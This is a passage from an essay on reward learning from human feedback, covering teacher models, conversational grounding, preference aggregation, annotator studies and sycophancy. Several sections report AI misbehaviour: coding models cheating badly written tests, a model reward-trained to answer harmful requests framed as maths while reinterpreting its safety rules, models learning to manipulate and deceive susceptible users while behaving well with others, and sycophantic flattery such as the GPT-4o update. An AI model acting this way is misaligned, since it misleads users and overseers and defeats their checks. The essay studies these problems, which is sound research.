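However, the simulated descriptions were very different from anything a person would say. Each of the 10,000 gave the value of one combination of joint positions, speeds and movements. Descriptions may have done so well because each gives the value of a single step, whereas a rating gives only the total for up to 50 steps, and the reward model has to infer how much each step contributed. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be challenging.

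The experiment also showed, surprisingly, that how closely a learned reward matches the true one can be a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. For a simulated four-legged robot, the match was close, but the policy still performed poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the match was weak, yet some policies were nearly as good as the expert. This was clearest with demonstrations, where a reward that simply favours expert-like movement can train a good policy even if its values are very different from those of the true reward.

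Combining all six kinds of feedback by averaging their reward models matched the best single kind for one walking robot, but did no better than the average single kind for another. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't solve the problem. *MAVRL* (2026) instead learns one reward function from all the feedback, using a separate formula for how likely each kind of feedback is under a given reward. This makes the evidence view's method of multiplying probabilities practical for larger problems. *MAVRL* reports that this approach recovered the reward better and produced more robust policies across a range of benchmarks.

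Neither method tests whether interpretation helps. The simulated teachers in the 2025 experiment had no intentions for the learner to recognise, and their ratings did not depend on what they expected the learner to conclude. Their errors were also random, whereas real people might make the same mistake in both their ratings and their comparisons. Adding a second kind of feedback would then make the learner more confident but no more accurate. People might instead favour one option when comparing and another when rating, as Slovic's gamblers did when choosing between bets and pricing them.

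### When the learner assumes too much

The most serious argument against interpreting feedback as teaching is that the person may not be teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal teacher as pedagogic is always at least as bad as taking a pedagogic teacher literally. In one example, a robot that wrongly assumed its owner was being pedagogic became too confident that the owner drank only coffee.

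In the example of the robot learning whether it may walk on the grass, a literal owner uses permitted grass half the time, while a pedagogic owner always does. Suppose the robot initially considers the grass equally likely to be permitted or forbidden, then sees its owner cross the garden once. It receives a penalty of 1 for asking, and a penalty of 4 for either damaging forbidden grass or avoiding permitted grass from then on.

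The owner takes the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal gives permission a probability of 1/3. Avoiding the grass would then cost 4/3 on average, so it asks. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic is certain that the grass is forbidden and doesn't ask. The average costs, counting the cases in which she walks on the grass, are:

| | Robot assumes she is literal | Robot assumes she is pedagogic |
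|---|---|---|
| Owner is pedagogic | 0.5 | 0 |
| Owner is literal | 0.75 | 1 |

The proof covers any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. It starts with a pedagogic person and a robot that expects one. Replacing that robot with a literal one can't improve the result, because the first robot was already the best response to a pedagogic person. Then replacing the person with a literal one can't improve it, because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Finally, bringing back the first robot can't improve it, because the literal robot was the best response to a literal person. The final pair, a literal person and a robot that expects a pedagogic one, therefore does no better than any of the others.

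The proof shows which of the two mistakes is worse, but it doesn't show that the literal robot is always the better choice. In the garden example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of owners are pedagogic, so a designer would need to know how people behave to choose between the two robots.

Milli and Dragan therefore used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group only had to score points. The other group knew that another person would learn from their path, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This group often took detours over several safe colours, or walked back and forth on them.

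As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. In simulations, the pedagogic robot had been clearly better with such people. Its model of teachers came from cognitive science, with the parameters that had best matched human demonstrations.

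Part of the explanation is that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop of about ten percentage points would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways that the researchers didn't identify.

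One might expect a better model of people to solve this. But when the pedagogic robot used a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's movements far better, it was no better at working out the rules. A model can even improve at predicting what people do and get worse at revealing what they want. The proof of this uses an example that we can translate into housework. A robot has to tell whether its owner wants a quick clean or a thorough one, and it has these records:

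| What she wanted | "Hurry up" | "Fine" | "Do it properly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick clean (3 times) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Thorough clean (6 times) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model, she answers "fine" a third of the time whether or not she wants a thorough clean. If the robot assumes that both kinds of job are equally common, it learns nothing from "fine". A less accurate model raises this to two-thirds when she wants a thorough clean. The robot then gives "thorough" a probability of 2/3 after "fine", which matches the records. The model's error cancels the robot's error about how common the jobs are, since thorough cleans are twice as common as the other kind. A designer who corrected only the model's error would make the robot worse. Something similar may have happened when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge by partial return. The model fitted people's answers better, but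 the learned reward was worse.

Milli and Dragan conclude that designers might do better to build simple robots that are easy to teach than robots that make strong assumptions about their teachers. Sumers and colleagues partly address this problem with a listener that estimates how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Even their listeners that made a fixed assumption about this did better than the literal listener, but the pedagogic robot did not do better than the literal robot. One likely reason is that language gives the listener more evidence about the speaker. Choosing a description over an instruction suggests that the speaker is planning ahead, whereas someone who steps on an orange tile may be teaching or just walking to the goal.

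In designing a learner, the harm a wrong inference could do matters as much as the average accuracy of its inferences. The learner can use the pedagogic reading to decide what to ask about while still acting cautiously, as the literal robot did in the garden. It can also give the teacher an easy way to say that she is teaching, so it doesn't have to guess.

### Replies in conversation

When Sumers and colleagues trained their learner on free comments in 2020, they had to list the words people might use for each colour. Current language models have largely removed the need for such lists, so developers can train on what users say in conversation. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) does this for agents that recommend products. A model uses the user's reply to produce corrections, and the shopping agent learns from them.

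The method improved the agents' success rate for every kind of reply. It helped most when the user said what was wrong with the recommendation or gave a hint that let the agent deduce a missing preference. It helped slightly less when the user compared products, which requires the agent to understand finer trade-offs. Bare rejections were the hardest to learn from. Versions that didn't reason explicitly before answering did noticeably worse.

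A bare rejection is much less useful in a shop than in the cornfield. A dog that learns one of four directions is wrong has ruled out a quarter of the possibilities. An agent that learns a customer doesn't want one of 10,000 products has ruled out almost nothing, unless it can work out why she doesn't want it. If she has already rejected three expensive jackets and accepted a cheap pair of boots, the price is a reasonable guess. The advantage of explicit reasoning is consistent with agents making such guesses, though a model can also reach a better recommendation by reasoning without considering why the customer gave that reply.

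### Changing what a reward teaches

In a conversation, the user explains what was wrong with the agent's action after the agent has taken it. Developers can also put an explanation before the action, in the prompt. Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing tests, and some tests are so badly written that it can pass them by cheating. *Inoculation prompting* adds a line to the training prompt that permits the cheating or asks for it. The reward and the rewarded behaviour stay the same, but the model is now doing what the prompt asked. Developers do this to keep the model from cheating when the line is absent, or from learning that misconduct in general is acceptable.

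This makes sense on the message view. An actor whose director praises him for playing a liar convincingly doesn't conclude that she wants him to lie to her. But a simpler explanation is that the model learns to cheat only when the added line is present, so removing the line removes part of what triggered the cheating.

A developer could compare the effects of different lines. If the model has learned to respond to particular words, a nonsense phrase should work as well as a sentence that gives permission. If it responds to the meaning, the nonsense phrase should have less effect, and a paraphrase of the permission should still work as permission when it appears later. Even that wouldn't show that the model had inferred anything about the developer's intentions, since a model can associate a behaviour with a sentence's meaning without inferring why someone wrote it.

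Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied how context and reasons affect what a model learns from reward, though they did not test inoculation prompting. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. In 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in maths form rose from 8% to 82%. The rate also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but hardly at all for plain requests or those presented as a story.

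The prompt therefore strongly affected where the model applied what it had learned. But simple conditioning is enough to explain this result, because the maths form gives no reason why a harmful answer would be acceptable, and the model learned directly from the penalties to treat the two forms differently.

In a more direct test of interpretation, the researchers first trained copies of the model to follow five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. One version of the rules gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them, and a third derived most of them from American interests. The copies then went through the same reward training. If a model interpreted the new rewards in light of its rules' purpose, the reasons should have affected the results, but they made little difference. The copies gave harmful answers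 60% of the time after 60 steps, and about as often as the original model after 120. A copy that had never learned the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so the resistance didn't come from that rule in particular.

These results come from one fairly small model, and American interests are an odd reason for avoiding harm. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues, who found that explaining the values behind a model's rules made the model less likely to reinterpret the rules to justify breaking them. By contrast, they cite Jose and Stastny, who found that training on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent wider misconduct once a model had learned to hack. That finding is a reason for caution about inoculation prompting, although training on documents is different from adding a line to the prompt.

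The copies did produce interpretations in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. The copies reinterpreted their rules to allow what the reward had trained them to do, whereas a learner that treated the reward as a message would have revised its view of what the developers wanted. The original model gave harmful answers about as often with far less of this reasoning, so the reasoning can't have been necessary for learning the behaviour.

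## What conversation between people has that feedback lacks

When the rewards contradicted the rules that gpt-oss-20b had learned, the model could not ask the researchers which of the two they meant. A new employee whose manager praised her for breaking a written rule could ask him. Standard RLHF leaves out such questions, which people rely on all the time.

### Checking that the other person has understood

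*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she say no. To ask the question, Alan had to say the words, Barbara had to understand them, and Alan had to see that she did.

Clark and Brennan use the term "grounding" for the process by which two people add to their common ground, which is what both know and know that they share. In the presentation phase of each contribution, Alan says something for Barbara to consider. In the acceptance phase, she gives him evidence that she has understood. She may say "uh huh", keep looking at him or just answer, since a misunderstanding tends to show in the answer. When Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where, Groucho can tell that he has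 been misunderstood and has to try again.

People in conversation aim to understand each other well enough for their present purpose rather than perfectly, which Clark and Brennan think is impossible. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but people wouldn't repeat casual gossip back in this way.

An annotator's choice has a presentation phase but no acceptance phase. When she picks the left answer, the next pair appears with no sign of whether the reward model has learned that she liked the tone, the length or the facts. This lack of a reply is a bigger obstacle than the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding, such as being able to see each other and receiving messages without delay. Letters have only two (the reader can reread them and the writer can revise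 them before posting), but people still clear up misunderstandings by letter because they get replies.

Live training does better because the teacher sees what the agent does next and can correct it. An annotator could get something similar if the system occasionally told her what it had concluded, for example that she seems to prefer shorter answers, and let her disagree. That would be communication from agent to teacher, which Metz and colleagues consider necessary for effective teaching but leave out of their framework.

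A chatbot's users get replies, but much of the feedback that shaped the chatbot came from other people. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that speakers referred to figures less efficiently when their partner hadn't taken part in an earlier conversation about them. Speakers treated a partner who had only heard that conversation much like one who knew nothing about it. A model trained on annotators' choices is like the partner who only listened, because it may have learned a lot about how people like to be answered but hasn't worked anything out with this particular user.

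### How often language models check

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models check their understanding as people do. They took 300 written conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model-written messages.

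One student wrote that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. Her teacher asked whether she meant a head girl. GPT-3.5 generated a congratulatory reply that described being class leader as a big responsibility.

Across the three kinds of conversation, GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than the people to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question or simply acknowledge what the other person had said. In the emotional-support conversations, the shares of messages were:

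| Type of message | Human supporter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, with a prompt to do more of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |

The last column shows that a simple instruction made the model ask more questions, but it asked far more follow-up questions than the human supporters did, and at different points. Its few clarifying questions came at the same points as the supporters' less often than chance would predict.

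To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages, testing it throughout. Training on example conversations didn't change how well the timing of its checks matched people's. Training on preferences made the match worse, and more preference training made it worse still. The effect on frequency was mixed, since follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Preference training therefore mostly affected when this model checked. In a set of Llama models trained on people's preferences, both frequency and timing got worse.

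The preference data for Mistral suggest a reason. Only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. These preferences were synthetic, so they don't show directly what human annotators like. But anyone who compares single replies has a reason to mark questions down, because a good question helps only in the next turn, which the annotator never sees. Christiano's contractors, by contrast, could see progress, such as a car in Enduro catching up with the one in front.

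#### Real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real use, comparing two collections of chats with OpenAI's models to a third in which a person played the assistant.

| Share of the speaker's turns | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User clarifies something | 6% | 3% |
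| Assistant clarifies something | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

In their summary, Shaikh and colleagues report that language models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison are the models' own users. Human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models did. They may have had less need to, since their users seldom had to correct them, and Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult. The difference in follow-up questions is more convincing, because users asked about 16 times as many as the language models did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

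Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one of the collections, a user's message had a 12% chance of signalling a problem at the start of a conversation and a 30% chance if the previous message had signalled one. About one session in ten began with the user retrying a request from the previous half hour.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. Some requests need no questions, such as converting one data type to another in a program. Others are too vague to answer, such as "I need to remove a heart". A model scores a point if it asks the right kind of question when one is needed and none otherwise. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when a second model predicted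 which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarifying, although a list of common causes seems a reasonable first reply. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined effort, and that they pack more into each turn when changing speakers takes a lot of effort. A model can write a page in seconds, so a long answer may take the user less effort than a clarifying question would. But she still has to read it, which wastes her time if it answers the wrong question.

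#### Training models to ask

Annotators may undervalue clarifying questions because they see only one turn, and one remedy is to judge a reply by what happens afterwards. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) simulated the next turns of a conversation and based the preference labels on the result, so a question was rated well if it led to an answer that fit what the user meant. This modestly improved performance on ambiguous factual questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) similarly rewards a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

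What developers reward therefore seems to be the main reason models rarely ask questions. Most of the measurements above are of models from 2023 to early 2025, and later models may ask more often.

### Knowing who is speaking

If Alan's neighbour wants short answers and Barbara wants long ones, Alan can give each of them what they want, but a reward model can't if it receives their choices without their names. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model.

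Suppose half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones. They compare three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Value to people who like short answers | Value to people who like long answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A paragraph | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A page | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If every annotator always picks the answer she values more, each pair of answers splits the annotators evenly. The reward that best fits these choices gives all three answers the same score. Both groups would be fairly happy with the paragraph, but training on this reward doesn't push the policy toward it. The fitted reward matches neither group's preferences, and the length of the policy's answers will depend on something else, such as a tendency from earlier training.

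Now suppose 60% like short answers. The line wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative and gets the highest score. The other 40% receive an answer worthless to them. The line's average value is 6, while the paragraph's is still 8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data on every pair of options, the fitted reward ranks the options by how often each one wins on average, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking does not reflect how strongly people feel. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This greatly harms the few who need it.

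They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Random mistakes can sometimes help, as they did with the safe and risky actions, but only if the mistakes actually reflect how much people care. If our annotators were evenly split and followed the noisy-rational model with β = 1, people who like short answers would still pick the paragraph over the line 12% of the time, because they value the two similarly. People who like long answers would almost always pick the paragraph, so it would win 56% of its comparisons and get the highest score. If 60% liked short answers, though, the line would still win slightly more often.

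Because the fitted reward works like a vote, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose again that 60% like short answers and nobody makes mistakes. If everyone who likes long answers said they preferred the paragraph to the page, the paragraph would win 70% of its comparisons and the line only 60%. They would then get the paragraph, which is worth 8 to them, instead of the line, which is worth 0.

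#### A partial repair

The designer can give the reward model the annotator's identity if it was recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for cases where it wasn't. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single number. The range is wide for answers that people disagree about, so the system can choose answers whose worst case is tolerable.

They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no record for the reward model of which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The best version of the new method, which scored answers by nearly their worst case, reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell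 only from 68% to 66%.

This recovers some of the information lost when annotators' feedback is combined. The developer can learn that people disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees or why. A cautious policy may also avoid a controversial answer that would have suited the user.

#### Who disagrees

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses a code to link each score to a profile of the person who gave it, information that most datasets discard. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who answered a survey about themselves and then talked to 21 language models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored the replies from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about values and controversial subjects, so the data contain more disagreement than everyday use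 would.

Where people came from affected which models they liked. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. But the rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation and with chance differences between samples of 100 people. Some disagreement remained even when the subject was the same. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people wrote nearly identical messages asking whether God exists, and their scores for the replies still differed.

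Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens if a small group chooses one model for everyone. Groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US sample, models chosen by 100 white participants seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by 100 representative participants, but they suited non-white people less well. No model would have been the first choice of more than 45% of the US sample, even when people compared it with just three others.

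Labels such as nationality or religion would be of limited help to a reward model because people with the same label disagree. A system would need to learn about the individual. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can learn about its users, much as a shopkeeper gets to know a regular customer. Kirk and colleagues took the first step towards this for annotators by identifying each one with a pseudonymous code.

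### Wanting to understand

In his cooperative principle, Grice assumes that both people want the exchange to succeed. If a friend asks what you think of her business plan, she may hope for praise, but you can work out that she needs to know about a flaw in it. A policy trained on her approval would get more reward for praising the plan, unless she rewards honesty. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting habit of saying what pleases the person instead of what is true or useful.

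*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of five AI assistants, which judged a text more favourably if the user claimed to like it and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. To look for a cause, the researchers examined a set of people's preferences between answers. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This can happen even if annotators don't want flattery, because they may share the error and so fail to notice it.

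*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of training language models on users' own approval. The researchers used ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative or deceptive replies, and the models learned to give such replies. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else.

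This result suggests that better interpretation will not solve the problem by itself. To treat the 2% differently, the model had to infer something about the person from what she wrote, as a good listener does, but it used the inference to win her approval. A learner can get better at reading people without becoming more cooperative, because cooperation depends on what it gains from reading them correctly. The robot in the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has no reason to flatter, since it receives the human's actual payoff. Nobody can supply that payoff in practice, so developers use ratings instead.

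#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong and said that, as well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

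The update had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead.

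Each thumbs-up trained the model to produce more replies like the one rated, whatever the user had meant by it. Users may have been right about how a reply made them feel, but OpenAI wanted to know whether it had helped them.

Later models seem to have improved by some measures. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own test, which used prompts designed to provoke them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. The incentive to produce such replies is harder to remove, because participants in the same research rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more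 willing to use the model again.

### People also flatter and misunderstand

Comparing feedback with an ideal conversation would be unfair, because in real conversations people flatter their bosses, give directions to strangers and leave meetings with different ideas of what they agreed.

Misunderstandings with a chatbot differ only in degree from misunderstandings with a person. Either can ask for clarification or answer the wrong question, and the user can correct them. An annotator's position is different in kind because she cannot find out that the system has misunderstood her. This results from how developers collect labels, and they could change it by showing her what the system has inferred.

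Not knowing the other person is also less of a problem in a chat than in a reward model. A shop assistant starts with general assumptions about customers and adjusts them as soon as a particular customer speaks, and a language model can do the same in a chat. A single reward fitted to thousands of anonymous choices works more like an election, which is a form of social interaction but not a conversation. Unlike voters, though, the people making those choices may not know what they are contributing to.

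Flattery is the hardest case for the comparison between feedback and conversation. A courtier who praises the king's terrible poem usually knows that it is terrible and can admit this to others. He also has reasons to be honest that compete with his wish to please, such as affection for the king or fear of being found out. If a policy learns only from approval, nothing in its training competes with pleasing the person. That seems to me a difference in kind, even though approval also shapes how children learn to talk to people.

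The difference becomes one of degree once the developer also rewards something besides approval, such as answers that pass a factual check. The GPT-4o episode suggests that this can work, but that the balance between these rewards is easy to upset. A developer could also ask for the rating after the user has acted on the advice and seen the result. Friends often get this later judgment without asking, because they meet again.

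## Why applications left human factors out, and what that cost

Annotators work alone and get no reply by design. Metz and colleagues object that applications often disregard human factors. This objection is too broad, because researchers who built interactive learning systems were studying the people who taught them long before chatbots became popular.

### Early studies of teachers

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reviews about a decade of experiments in which people trained robots, email classifiers, music recommenders and image classifiers. Some of these experiments concerned active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels. This reduces the number of labels needed, but designers had assumed that people would keep answering as long as the learner kept asking. In one study, a robot that constantly asked questions learned faster than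 one that waited for examples, but the people teaching it found the questions annoying, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching. Robots that asked only some of the time learned just as fast, and people preferred them.

Other studies found that people wanted to say more than the system could accept. One team showed people explanations of how an email classifier had sorted messages and invited them to correct it in any way they liked. The team used paper mock-ups so that the system would look unfinished and people would feel free to criticise it. The roughly 500 comments included new features for the classifier to use and changes to the weight of existing ones. In another study, people taught a simulated drone through demonstrations, feedback or examples of a concept, and nobody used feedback alone.

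Better interfaces also helped people train better models. The program CueFlik learned to recognise a kind of image from examples. Users who saw only its best and worst matches trained significantly better models than users who saw every image in ranked order. People also trained better models in the same amount of time when they had a history and an undo button. One user compared working without undo to typing without a backspace key.

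These were mostly small systems, and the person teaching often wanted to use what she had trained. The objection better fits later work, in which deep networks learned from thousands of comparisons, though developers there also thought about the people making them.

### The annotators of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers favoured candidates whose judgements matched their own, then trained the people they hired, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The annotators could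 therefore check what the researchers meant, but they couldn't check what the reward model had learned.

The written instructions defined *helpful*, *truthful* and *harmless*, with examples, so the annotators were partly applying OpenAI's standards. Those standards changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

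The instructions may also have affected the model's style. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When the researchers asked InstructGPT what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect the instruction was partly responsible.

For each request, an annotator rated each of four to nine answers on a scale of 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The formula for the reward model uses only these pairs and leaves out the ratings, the yes-or-no responses, and any information about the annotator.

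Pairs of these annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Careful selection therefore doesn't seem to have produced more consistent annotators, unless the second group had easier material.

If every comparison has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes, 73% agreement means each annotator is right about 84% of the time. But some of the disagreement may come from people not having talked to each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that researchers agreed on between 65% and 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they had discussed them. Discussion may have improved their judgement or just made them conform, but either way, most of their disagreements weren't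 fixed differences in taste.

### Why the simple approach lasted

Cost is the best-documented reason. Ouyang and colleagues say they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each because more labels would have cost more. This was sensible if mistakes are random. If a developer can afford three labels from annotators who are right 84% of the time, each label on a new pair gives about 0.37 bits of information about which answer is better, so labelling three pairs gives about 1.1 bits. If three annotators label the same pair instead, the majority is right 93% of the time, but the majority label gives only about 0.6 bits. However, single labels don't show the developer where people disagree.

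The claim that comparisons are especially consistent has less support. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, used 16 annotators chosen from 50 candidates, and their agreement still ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the kind of task. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used ratings instead of comparisons because earlier research had found that people agreed most when they saw several outputs together and rated each one.

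Simple models of people also keep learning tractable, as Lindner and El-Assady concede. That explains why nobody models an annotator's boredom, but not why developers discard her identity, which would add only one input to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had some reason to ignore it. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the fifth group and 72.4% accurate on the groups they were trained on, so the annotators' identity made little difference. But OpenAI had chosen these people partly because they agreed with its researchers, and a wider group might have differed more.

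In research on robots and games, simulated teachers also made it easy to leave people out. A researcher who simulates the teacher knows the true reward and can measure exactly how well an algorithm recovers it. With a real person, nobody knows the true reward, and every new version of the algorithm needs fresh feedback, which is why Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered real people too slow for a benchmark. They noted that earlier researchers had tested their methods on simulated teachers that never made mistakes, although Christiano and colleagues had also used real people.

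Lee and colleagues tested two leading methods with six simulated teachers, on two walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm. One teacher was perfect, one followed the noisy-rational model, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Of the other three, one skipped pairs of clips when neither was any good, one called close pairs equal, and one gave more weight to the end of each clip. Both methods often did badly with the two teachers who gave wrong answers. On a four-legged robot, the teachers who could skip a pair or call it equal did better than the perfect one, which suggests that an interface shouldn't force people to choose. But none of the six had a lasting preference for something irrelevant, such as a longer clip, and Lindner and El-Assady pointed out that the faults weren't based on data from real people.

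The separation between research fields probably contributed too. Amershi and colleagues observe that each field had its own name for much the same activity, such as "relevance feedback" in search and "programming by demonstration" in robotics, so researchers could easily miss each other's results. But Bradley Knox, who developed TAMER with Peter Stone and later studied how people compare clips, co-wrote *Power to the People* with Amershi, so at least some people who worked on reward learning knew this research well.

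Finally, the simple method worked. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The final training of the large model took less than 2% of the computing GPT-3 had needed. With results like these, a company had little reason to spend months redesigning its labelling interface. However, the annotators who judged the results came from the same suppliers as those who had labelled the training data. If both groups liked the same irrelevant feature, a model that learned to produce it would have looked like an improvement.

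### Confident mistakes

Hosking and colleagues looked for such shared preferences. In their first experiment, they asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Different crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on the scores would have only weakly discouraged them.

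The crowdworkers also struggled to judge one quality at a time. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers rated these answers lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the facts were no less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence how they judge each kind of error.

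In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either very confidently or very cautiously. They then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers found factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write confidently | 2.2% | 24.6% |

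Crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did when the writing was cautious, but only about a tenth as many when it was confident. The confident answers appeared to contain the fewest errors, although they contained the most. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased, and they checked only 300 examples for each kind of error. Still, small mistakes in their checking wouldn't explain so large a difference.

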